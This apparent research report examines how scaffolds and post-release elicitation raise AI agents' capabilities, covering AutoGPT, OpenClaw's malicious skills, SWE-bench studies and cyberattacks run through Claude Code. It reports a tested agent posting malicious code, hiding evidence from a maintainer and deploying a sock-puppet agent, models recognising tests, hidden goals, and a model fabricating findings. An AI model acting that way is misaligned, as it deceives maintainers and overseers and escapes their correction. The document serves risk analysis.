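Part of Christiano's case rests on how agents like AutoGPT work. A language model does small jobs that people understand and passes on results they can read. At each step it does roughly what it predicts a person would approve of. Nobody has to give the whole system a score to maximise, which leaves less room for *reward hacking*, where a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. He thought that agents might become as useful as people before reward hacking became serious.

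Better scaffolds would also let developers reach the same level of ability with a weaker model. Christiano considered this safer because he thought a model was more likely to hide its real goals if developers trained a larger, more complex system as a single unit. Splitting work into readable pieces also gives people more places to check it and step in.

He also worried about what would happen if people neglected agents. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on scaffolds, and scaffolds mattered a lot, the result would be a growing overhang, which he compared to "dry tinder". Once agents became profitable, investment would rise sharply and the delayed gains would arrive in a short time.

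He later said the part of his argument about public knowledge was probably more important. Developers decide how carefully to guard a model by estimating what a thief could do with it, so they will guard it badly if they underestimate the model's abilities. Governments respond largely to the dangerous abilities they can see. Even a cautious developer can fail if it wrongly believes, for example, that its models cannot distinguish a test from real use. Published results help outsiders most, because people who work with the models every day already have a sense of what the models can do.

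Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. He also made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from the resulting acceleration.

### The value of a later day

Christiano put rough numbers on the overhang argument. He guessed that if work on agents speeds up AI progress by one day now, it will slow progress later by 0.5 days, because the easy improvements will already have been made. He was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a day in the later period, when AI systems are very powerful, is worth about twice as much as a day now, because more people would be working on the risks and could study systems closer to the dangerous ones.

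Let *r* be the number of days that come back and *v* the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net effect of one day of acceleration, measured in present days, is

*r* × *v* − 1

With his figures, this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. The trade breaks even when *r* equals 1/*v*, so a modest change in either guess would make the result positive or negative.

| Days that come back (*r*) | A later day is worth the same (*v* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*v* = 2) | Worth four times as much (*v* = 4) |
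|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Even with *v* fixed at 2, his range for *r* gives results from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 of a day. If no time is recovered later, acceleration is a pure loss, however valuable later days are. Christiano's views on policy make acceleration look better. He thought a day of policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected its value to double several more times. At *v* = 4, recovering a quarter of a day is enough to break even.

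Readers of his post challenged both quantities. One pointed out that people who practise on weak agents also learn how to build strong ones quickly when better models arrive. That would lower *r*, and Christiano accepted that it could even be negative for some kinds of progress. Another noted that the calculation assumes the next big improvement won't be fatal, because a later day is worth nothing if it comes after the disaster.

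Even if this trade is a net loss, sharing information could still be worthwhile, because Christiano thought its benefits were five to ten times as large as its harms. But he thought the harms were low partly because of the days regained later, so anyone who rejects the overhang argument should also lower that ratio.

Another commenter suggested asking whether someone would have built the agent anyway. If users are about to make something like ChaosGPT, it is better to run a controlled trial before the model's release. Building a better ChaosGPT that nobody else would have tried is much harder to justify.

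### Would agents stay readable?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, agreed that sharing information was probably good. He disagreed that better agents would be good for safety, because he didn't expect them to look like AutoGPT. He wrote that AutoGPT did not work, and that he knew of hardly any task where splitting the work among several calls to a model did better than a good prompt.

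Habryka expected developers to use *end-to-end training* instead. They would put a model in a complicated environment, let it act and reward it for the final result. The model would then learn to do more of its planning internally, where it would be hard to check. He considered this among the worst ways to build safe agents.

Christiano replied that models already did much better when they wrote out their reasoning, a skill they had learned by copying people. He expected the gaps between instant answers, written reasoning and tool use to keep growing. He gave a 50% chance that splitting up tasks would help about as much as written reasoning had. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance, and that agents trained that way would still work in steps that people could follow, at least on the surface.

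Another participant brought up Voyager, a scaffold that let a language model play Minecraft. When its developers removed parts of it, performance fell. Habryka accepted this as a good example, but he suspected that a company like OpenAI would get the same performance from training, with only a thin scaffold.

Habryka was right about the method. Reinforcement learning produced a large gain on the AIME for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, also used a model trained with reinforcement learning, and by 2026 training provided much of the capability that scaffolds used to provide.

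Christiano's predictions about what the resulting agents would look like were more accurate. The performance gap between quick answers and written reasoning grew, as the AIME scores of GPT-4o and o1 illustrate, and agents still use browsers and programming tools made for people. But their reasoning is less reliably readable than he hoped, as R1-Zero's mixing of languages and Astra's unwritten reasoning show.

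His claim about safety has held up worst, and some of the evidence against it comes from him. In November 2026, Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto about a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had tested earlier that year. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that, by Christiano's account, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge and then hid the evidence from the project's maintainer. It also set up a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable.

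A person can easily understand every step of that plan. In 2023, Christiano wrote that even the models of the time would avoid plans that people found unacceptable. His argument required steps that people could both understand and accept, but training that rewards results can produce steps that people understand and would not accept.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

At the same lectures, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Patel (2026) asked him about the coming year in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on 16 November. Christiano put the risk nearer 10% than 1%. He also gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, AI much better than people at almost everything, if developers didn't slow down.

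Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which might take six to twelve months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

This doesn't contradict his earlier position, because publishing what a model can do is different from developing training methods that a rival could steal. But some of what he now believes weakens the arithmetic of 2023, since a later day is worth twice as much as an earlier one only if people can recognise the danger and use the extra time. He told Patel that risk assessment and governance were probably too immature to notice when things started to go wrong. He also feared that companies would have a lot to lose by slowing down later, because someone could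 steal their systems and continue.

The case for measuring capabilities looks stronger than it did. Christiano now calls it an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Measurement has also become harder. In another of the Toronto lectures, Christiano warned that AI systems can now recognise tests and adjust their behaviour (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In 2023, he had used that ability as an example of something developers might wrongly rule out.

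### OpenClaw

OpenClaw followed the same path as AutoGPT, but with models good enough to make it useful. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of this open-source personal assistant in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer and connects a language model to calendars, messaging apps and smart-home devices. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that the number of running copies rose from 1,000 to more than 21,000 in the last week of January 2026.

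Much of what OpenClaw can do comes from *skills*, which are written instructions for performing a task. A new skill can extend what a released model does without any training. *VeriGrey* (2026), a paper on testing agents for weaknesses, notes that anyone can upload a skill to the public registry, ClawHub. One of the most downloaded skills lets an agent find and install others by itself.

Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that the registry grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in the 91 days to 22 June. Growth had peaked by then, since March alone accounted for 26,229 of the skills listed in June.

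Security problems appeared as soon as adoption took off. In late January, a researcher at the security company DepthFirst found that an attacker could take control of a user's OpenClaw system if the user clicked a malicious link. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) dates the release of the fix to 30 January. The flaw became public shortly afterwards, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*.

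Malicious skills were harder to deal with. Researchers found more than 230 between 27 January and 1 February, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). Many posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media, and their instructions tricked people into installing malware. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, later reported that the security firm Bitdefender had judged about 17% of the early skills it analysed to be malicious.

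OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, check every skill on the registry. *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reported that the scanning was in place on 9 February, within two weeks of the first discoveries. In March, the Chinese government moved to restrict OpenClaw at state agencies and banks.

Scanning was introduced quickly but missed a lot. Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. VirusTotal had flagged about 25% of the skills these reviewers thought needed human review, and the best of three scanners had flagged 61%. A skill could need review without being malicious, and the sample came from a pool of 276 skills, so these figures do not give the share of dangerous skills in the whole registry.

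Users weren't filling the gap either, since 78% of skills had no stars or comments. During the study, outsiders also lost access to a public archive of skill files and to the text of users' comments.

The length of the warning depends on where you start counting. People had listed fraud and cyberattacks as risks of such agents in April 2023, nearly three years before criminals targeted OpenClaw's users. But the malicious skills appeared in the same week that adoption surged, so counting from the surge, there was almost no warning. Even a response within two weeks came after the attacks had begun.

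The damage was limited because these attacks stole from individual users. A similar delay would matter much more if an agent gave its users a new way to do serious harm. No single company could have switched OpenClaw off, because it runs on users' own machines and works with models from several developers, including DeepSeek's open-weight ones. More time also did not guarantee a safer design. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, still did not automatically turn on the sandbox that isolates untrusted code from the rest of a user's computer.

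## Coding agents: measuring how much a released model still gains

AutoGPT and OpenClaw made released models more useful without retraining them, but we can't tell from their histories by how much. Better figures exist for programming, because developers have run the same models in many different scaffolds on the same tasks. In 2024, a good scaffold could nearly double a model's score. The strongest models of 2026 usually score only a little higher with an elaborate scaffold than with a simple one, probably because developers now train models to do much of what scaffolds used to do.

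### SWE-bench Verified

Most of the figures come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a report of a bug or missing feature that a programmer later fixed or added. The agent gets the report and the code from before that change, and has to edit the code. Hidden tests check that the bug is fixed or the feature works, and that existing features still work. The agent's score is the percentage of tasks where it passes both checks.

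OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a version of SWE-bench that the company made with the benchmark's original researchers. Software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, and OpenAI rejected 68.3% of them, mostly because the issue description was too vague or the tests could fail a correct solution. OpenAI uses the benchmark to track how well its models can act on their own, which it treats as a possible risk. It noted that GPT-4's score on an easier set of SWE-bench tasks ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. OpenAI concluded that risk assessments have to allow for improvements made by outsiders, and that developers should keep repeating their tests.

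People can raise a fixed model's score by giving it better tools or instructions. Anthropic, for example, found that its models sometimes got a file's location wrong after moving to another folder, so it built an editing tool that accepts only full paths. Developers can also tell the model to reproduce the bug before it tries to fix it.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages per task. The model scored about 33%, compared with 62.2% for the best public scaffold known to use it.

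Some of that difference may come from Anthropic's own training rather than the scaffold, because Anthropic released an upgraded version of the model under the same name in October 2024. The first three scores below are for the upgraded version, and the last two date from after its release.

| Date | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | Independent run by Princeton University's HAL team | 38% |
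| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic's own, with two tools | 49% |
| 29 October 2024 | OpenHands, an open-source scaffold | 53% |
| By the end of 2024 | Best public scaffold | 62.2% |
| Early 2025 | CodeMonkeys, from Stanford | 57.4% |

When Anthropic published its 49% score, it said that developers would quickly find ways to improve on it. The best score then rose by 13 points within ten weeks. This fits the optimists' view well, since several groups made moderate gains and anyone could follow the scores.

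Some of the smaller improvements may not be real gains, though. Ganhotra (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, found that OpenHands had used Anthropic's prompt and editing tool almost unchanged. The two systems solved 205 of the same tasks, OpenHands alone solved another 60, and Anthropic's scaffold alone solved another 40. An OpenHands developer told him that identical runs usually give different results, so chance could explain much of the four-point difference.

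Part of the rise also came from higher spending. The HAL team's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists a cost of $67 for its 38% run. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab built CodeMonkeys to use much more computation by having the model attempt each task many times and write tests to help choose between the attempts. Its run cost about $2,300, or 34 times as much as the HAL run.

The scores are also somewhat too high. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) cites an estimate, from research on three systems including OpenHands, that weak tests inflate scores by an average of 6.2 percentage points.

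*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the public leaderboard, found a similar range of scores, from 33.6% to 63.4%, across nine scaffolds that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three successive entries from the software company EPAM scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8%, though their model label may cover both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Some scores on the leaderboard are published without the methods behind them, as the top two were in late December 2024. A score is enough to warn people that an ability exists, but defenders also need the method to estimate how much it would cost others to reproduce it.

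### METR's experiment

In March 2024, METR published a more controlled measurement of how much a modest effort by an outsider, such as someone who had stolen the model, might improve a model's capabilities. METR tested its agents on 195 tasks that it had not used to develop them. The tasks fell into 12 families, including programming, repairing servers, easy hacking exercises and questions that required web searches. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point performance had levelled off.

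METR built four scaffolds, each more elaborate than the last:

1. The basic one gave the model a command line and Python.
2. The second used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
3. The third added web browsing, file editing, image input and tools for structured reasoning.
4. The fourth had the model propose eight actions at every step and took the one that a second model rated highest. METR had trained this second model on 8,947 human ratings.

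It also tested several versions of GPT-4, starting with the base model, which had been through the main training run but none of OpenAI's further training.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | Most elaborate | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's further training added about 25 points, roughly as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. An August 2023 version of AutoGPT did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

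METR gave reasons why these gains could be overestimates. It chose tasks difficult enough to separate its agents but not too difficult to do so, and it kept some task families only after an early agent had solved at least one task in them. Both choices exaggerate differences between agents. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so a better prompt might have raised the 5% and reduced the measured gain from OpenAI's training.

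Other limitations could have led METR to underestimate the gains. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI had probably done less training and outsiders might find more to improve. METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and full access to the parameters might have allowed larger gains. METR also left out some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations of the tasks.

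Eight points is much less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained, but METR was one team working on tasks it had kept aside. The Claude figure comes from a leaderboard, which shows the best result from dozens of teams that can design their scaffolds around a known benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues noted that the best scaffolds often included instructions specific to SWE-bench. A criminal group with one goal would be more like the leaderboard teams, because it could practise on that goal for months. METR's 8 points may therefore be a poor guide to what such a group could achieve.

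### A forecast for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted how far scores would rise. They used a model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two answers and choose the better one. The forecast had three steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the ratings of the best models by release date.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score.
3. Extend both to January 2026.

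They did this once with scores from their simple scaffold, for weak elicitation, and once with the best public scores included, for strong elicitation.

A good test of the weak forecast is mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line. Its developers at SWE-bench say they don't tune it to raise scores. The best model tested with it at the time was probably Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It scored 73.2% at medium effort according to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) and 76.8% at high effort according to *AgentSPEX* (2026). For strong elicitation, Anthropic's own score for the same model was 80.9%, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*.

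| Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 54% | 73% to 77% |
| Strong | 87% | About 81% |
| Difference | 33 points | 4 to 8 points |

The strong forecast was slightly early. Codesota's *SWE-bench* lists a score of 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 2026. The weak forecast was about 20 points too low, so the main error was overestimating how much difference elicitation would make.

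Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might invalidate their method, because nearly all their data came from older models. Reasoning models check their work and try again unprompted, so a simple scaffold now provides much of the gain that once required an elaborate one.

Scores approaching 100% only partly explain the narrower gap. In 2024, moving from the simple scaffold to the best one multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of success by about 3.3. For Claude Opus 4.5, it multiplies them by between 1.3 and 1.6.

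Memorisation is harder to rule out. Epoch AI rates the benchmark's contamination risk as high, so the solutions may have been in the models' training data. A model that has memorised a fix needs little help from a scaffold to produce it, so memorisation would narrow the gap even if scaffolds still helped on new problems.

### How much scaffold a strong agent needs

Evidence from other tasks suggests that the change is real. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested agents on MLE-bench, where the task is to build machine-learning systems for past competitions on the website Kaggle. They kept the model, hardware and time limit fixed and added the parts of a typical scaffold one kind at a time.

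The biggest gain came from letting the model run code while it worked. In one setup, the model wrote a complete program as text and got feedback only if the program crashed. In the other, it could inspect the data, run code and fix mistakes as it went. Strong open-weight models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 did much better in the second setup.

After that, making the setup more complex added very little. The researchers compared four ways of searching through possible solutions and found no significant difference between them. They then replaced the search program with Malena, a setup that gives the model one continuous 24-hour session and a few simple tools. Malena won medals more often than any of the four search methods.

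Teams of agents did no better. On a set of 14 tasks, one agent won medals 55.7% of the time, while three agents that could message each other won them 33.3% of the time. The three agents sometimes submitted a worse solution than the best one they had found, and would have reached 53.0% if they had always submitted their best.

Brilliantov and colleagues also compared Malena with four published scaffolds, this time on 30 tasks. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of the competitions, and the best published scaffold won them in 47.1%. No published scaffold did significantly better than Malena with any of the models tested. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, an older scaffold that directs the search itself did better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

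The researchers suggest that models trained to work as coding agents have learned to do much of what the scaffold used to do, and that weaker models still benefit from a scaffold because they have learned less of that work. They infer this from comparing models and did not train one to test it. They also acknowledge that some of their results are imprecise, that the competitions are public and that they may have tuned Malena more carefully than its rivals. A simple scaffold is also not always cheaper. The model's computation cost about $12 per run in Malena and $2 in one rival scaffold, because Malena resends its whole history at every step.

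Several other papers from 2026 report similar results. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) estimated how much of the variation in agents' ability on SWE-bench Verified came from the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two. Among agents whose models and scaffolds both appeared in several combinations, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. With only 35 runs, the scaffold's true share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench 2.0, another benchmark for agents, gave a similar split of 88%, 8% and 4%.

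On 642 harder programming tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the choice among three scaffolds explained 0.3% of the variation in success, and the choice among three models explained 2.7%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks and from chance. The scaffold affected token use much more than success, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

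*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) comes closest to measuring what a fixed model gains over time. Brilliantov and colleagues ran the same model in 35 successive releases of one scaffold, Qwen Code, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and found no statistically significant improvement.

A bad scaffold can still hide much of a model's capability. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which a strong model lost half its score or more when researchers moved it from a programming scaffold to a general-purpose one. These cases seem to conflict with results from *SWE-Serve* (2026), which compared mini-SWE-agent with the model makers' own scaffolds, and *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), which ran one model in five scaffolds.

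| Model | Tasks | Scores in different scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-Serve | 75.5% minimal, 73.6% OpenAI's own |
| Claude Opus 5 | SWE-Serve | 75.5% minimal, 69.8% Anthropic's own |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | SWEeper-Bench | 35.0% to 42.5% in five scaffolds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Small version of SWE-bench Verified | 68% programming, 34% general-purpose |
| GPT-5, medium effort | Small version of SWE-bench Verified | 46% programming, 12% general-purpose |

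The results are compatible if a scaffold now matters mainly when it hinders the model. Giving a strong model a command line and enough time will probably bring it close to its best score on programming tasks, but testing it with an unsuitable scaffold could miss half of what it can do.

An elaborate scaffold can also become a handicap when the model changes. *AgentSPEX* reports that one such scaffold's score fell from 78.0% to 71.2% when the model changed from Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor, Opus 4.6. The score with the simpler mini-SWE-agent fell by only about one point.

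### From public scaffolds to private training

This partly supports the optimists' argument. If a simple scaffold already brings out most of what a model can do, tests before release are more trustworthy and outsiders have less to discover later. The optimists' first premise, that gains after release are small, looks stronger for programming in 2026 than it did in 2024.

The second premise, that gains appear in public, looks weaker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 49% to 62.2% was visible on a public leaderboard, but when a developer gets a similar improvement from training, the public sees it all at once, as it did with o1. The jump *J* and the private lead *L* then both grow.

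In METR's figures, OpenAI's training accounted for about three-quarters of the 33-point gap between the GPT-4 base model in a basic scaffold and the finished model in the best scaffold. OpenAI did some of that training after GPT-4's release, but outsiders saw only the versions it chose to publish.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* reports how much scores changed between successive models in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 7 points more than Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5.1 scored slightly less than GPT-5. The gains were larger, about 16 to 18 points, for GLM 5 over GLM 4.6, GPT-5 mini over o4-mini, and MiniMax M2.5 over MiniMax M2. Changes in the scaffold's version and the effort settings may account for some of these differences. GLM 5 and MiniMax M2.5 are open-weight models, so nobody could have withdrawn them if the increase had turned out to matter.

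### The dispute over untapped ability

In October 2025, Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, argued on LessWrong that current models have a large overhang and that safety plans ignore it. He pointed out that when OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew about most of the abilities people later found in it. Companies put far more effort into building the next model than into studying the current one, so they never catch up. Many safety plans set red lines, levels of ability at which a developer must stop or add protections. If the overhang is large, a model may be far past a red line by the time a test shows it has crossed it.

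Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagreed. His best guess was that the overhang had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already brought out much of the easily reached ability. He accepted that models might have more untapped ability on messy tasks whose results are hard to check. To limit the uncertainty, he suggested assuming that a model could do as well on these tasks as on the kinds it was trained on. He thought using a very large amount of computation might give people the abilities of models 6 to 12 months ahead, but at a much higher price.

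Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, thought scaffolds made little difference on benchmarks like SWE-bench. He doubted that even the best scaffold available three years later would clearly help more than waiting six months for a better model. He worried more about training, because the success of reasoning models had convinced him that there had been an overhang there, and he did not know how much was left.

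Another commenter asked Alfour to name a task that models failed at but could do with better elicitation. Alfour listed techniques rather than tasks, and replied that people would know far more in three years, just as they now knew far more than three years earlier. That is a reasonable argument for expecting some surprises, but it doesn't show how large they would be.

Someone else suggested a better test, which was whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could, with the best possible elicitation, match current ones. SWE-bench scores give a rough answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded in October 2024, reached about 62–63% in the best public scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, scored about the same in mini-SWE-agent. The best elicitation therefore improved scores about as much as seven months of progress in models. That is close to the lower end of Greenblatt's range,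 though he was referring to computation alone and to newer models.

Extra computation still improves scores. Researchers raised Claude Opus 4.5's score in mini-SWE-agent from 70.9% to 77.6% by having it summarise many attempts, compare them and build on the best. The same method raised its Terminal-Bench 2.0 score from 46.9% to 59.1%. These gains are useful but much smaller than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores with its worst and best scaffolds.

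The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Greenblatt and Roger on programming, but we would expect them to be right there. Developers have trained models heavily for programming because coding agents earn them a lot of money and a computer can check most of the results. The scaffold can matter more on other tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a benchmark of reproducing scientific results but only 0.15 on a web browsing benchmark, although both estimates are very uncertain.

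Alfour's worry therefore applies most to abilities that developers have not tried to train. Robot control was one such surprise, at least to the public. Greenblatt made an exception for biological weapons. He thought it plausible that a decent amount of effort could make a model much more helpful with them than it first appears, and added that this makes open-weight models more dangerous than they look. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with such weapons, so a high coding score gives little assurance that testers have found everything a model could do in biology.

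## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

A coding agent that can find bugs in a program can also find ways to break into it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. The case tests the optimists' argument on a dangerous ability, with users who had good reason to hide what they had found. But the model ran on Anthropic's machines, so the company could see what the hackers were doing.

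### How the campaign worked

The group built a scaffold that directed several copies of Claude Code at once and tracked the progress of each attack. The scaffold connected the model mostly to ordinary open-source security tools, and the group wrote little hacking software of its own. The group elicited the model's capabilities privately, with modest engineering and no further training.

People chose the targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The model surveyed each target's network and looked for weaknesses, and a person decided whether to go ahead with a break-in. Once inside, the model searched for valuable data and sorted it, and a person approved what to steal. The model also kept written records, so another operator could take over.

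Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. The company gives typical times for two parts of an attack:

| Part of the attack | Model's time | Human operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Surveying a target, breaking in and looking around | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Searching a database and copying its contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

People supplied about 3–5% of the working time in these examples, less than the 10–20% that Anthropic estimates for the whole campaign. Even the higher figure probably understates the human share, because Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which would not capture the work of designing the scaffold.

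The model also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### How quickly Anthropic responded

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated how far the campaign extended, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It published its report about two months after detection, on 13 November.

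The report does not include the date the attacks began, so we can't calculate the delay in noticing, *d*. It was probably at least several days, because the model had kept track of its work over sessions spanning multiple days, and a handful of the break-ins had already succeeded.

Ten days is fast for an investigation but slow compared with the attacks. Each attempt at the first part of an attack took 1–4 hours, so a single copy of the model running nonstop could make 60 to 240 attempts in ten days. The actual number was presumably much lower, since Anthropic was closing accounts throughout.

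Banning an account stops the attackers from using the model, but they keep any access they have already gained to victims' systems. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed this access to other teams, who could continue without the model. The full response time, *R*, therefore includes the time each victim needed to find and remove the intruders, for which Anthropic gives no figures.

So the provider noticed the misuse, and it acted before most of the attacks succeeded but after some had.

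### How much warning there was

The early warnings about AutoGPT had already mentioned cyberattacks, but a general prediction doesn't tell defenders when to act or which tool to watch.

A much more specific sign came on 27 August 2025, when Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and extort money. The scheme affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, according to The Japan Times (2025). Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic's response included banning the accounts and tightening its filters, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude*.

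Anthropic also noticed the extortion case itself, but again only after people had been harmed. The delay is just as hard to calculate. Anthropic's November report dated its findings on the extortion to June 2025, while The Japan Times, citing the August report, wrote that the attacks had affected victims in the previous month.

The public therefore had about three weeks between the first detailed report of an attack run through a coding agent and Anthropic's detection of a more autonomous one. The espionage group had probably begun building its scaffold before the August report. Anthropic had known about the extortion for longer, perhaps three months, but had not yet told most of the people who needed to prepare.

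In the earlier extortion case, a person had directed the model's work closely, whereas the espionage group let the model run for hours between human decisions. Anthropic wrote that it had expected these abilities to develop, but that the speed and scale of the change stood out. Even with access to its own models and usage records, the company had underestimated *g*, the rate at which ability grows.

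### Two readings of the same report

To optimists, the campaign shows roughly how gradual deployment should work. A released model proved more dangerous in skilled hands than people had realised, and the first attackers to exploit this managed only a handful of break-ins before Anthropic began shutting them out. Espionage does serious damage, but it is far from the worst harm people fear from AI. Anthropic used what it learned to improve its automatic filters and started work on earlier detection. Its investigators also relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data, so the same kind of ability that helped the attackers shortened the response. The company has continued to find misuse, and the malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 of its labels for groups or operations under Anthropic's September 2026 report.

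Pessimists can point out that the first clear sign of largely autonomous hacking was a real attack. No test or public demonstration had prompted the response. A victim might have noticed an intruder, but only Anthropic could see that a model was doing most of the work. If the group had chosen a provider that watched its customers less closely, the public might never have heard about the campaign. We also can't tell how many cases a provider misses from the ones it catches.

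Outsiders had to take much of the account on trust. Anthropic's report does not name the victims, explain the evidence for blaming the Chinese state, or include the internet addresses and file signatures that defenders normally use to search their networks for the same attacker. Outside security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised it for giving so little technical detail. Signatures might have been less useful than usual because the group mostly used common tools, but some evidence would have let others check the 80–90% figure, which is important for judging how far the ability had advanced.

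Anthropic also suggested that people were probably misusing other leading models in similar ways, though it acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used. The suggestion may well be right, but the report gives no direct evidence for it.

Monitoring limited the damage, so the optimists have the better case on the response. But it detected attacks that were already under way and gave little notice before the first one, which favors the pessimists on warning. It also depended on the attackers using a model run by a company that was monitoring its use.

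### ARTEX and the attacks of 2026

A year later, many attackers were using models from companies that gave no sign of stopping them. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) is an alert about a scaffold that a Chinese developer had put on GitHub. Its stated purpose was penetration testing, in which a security specialist attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. ARTEX has no model of its own but works with models from many companies. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones, were the most common on the attackers' systems that investigators examined.

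This time, the gain was public from the start, and anyone could download the scaffold and see what it did. But the FBI dates the scaffold's release to July 2026 and its first known misuse to August at the latest, so there were at most two months of warning. There may have been much less, because *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) puts the release in August.

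Most people learned of the danger from attacks on South Korean banks, revealed on 30 September. A week later, Smalley (2026) reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that hackers had breached at least seven financial institutions and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. By 14 October, the regulator had counted 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records, according to Park (2026) in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. The regulator had also reviewed security at 555 firms and found deficiencies at 130 (23%).

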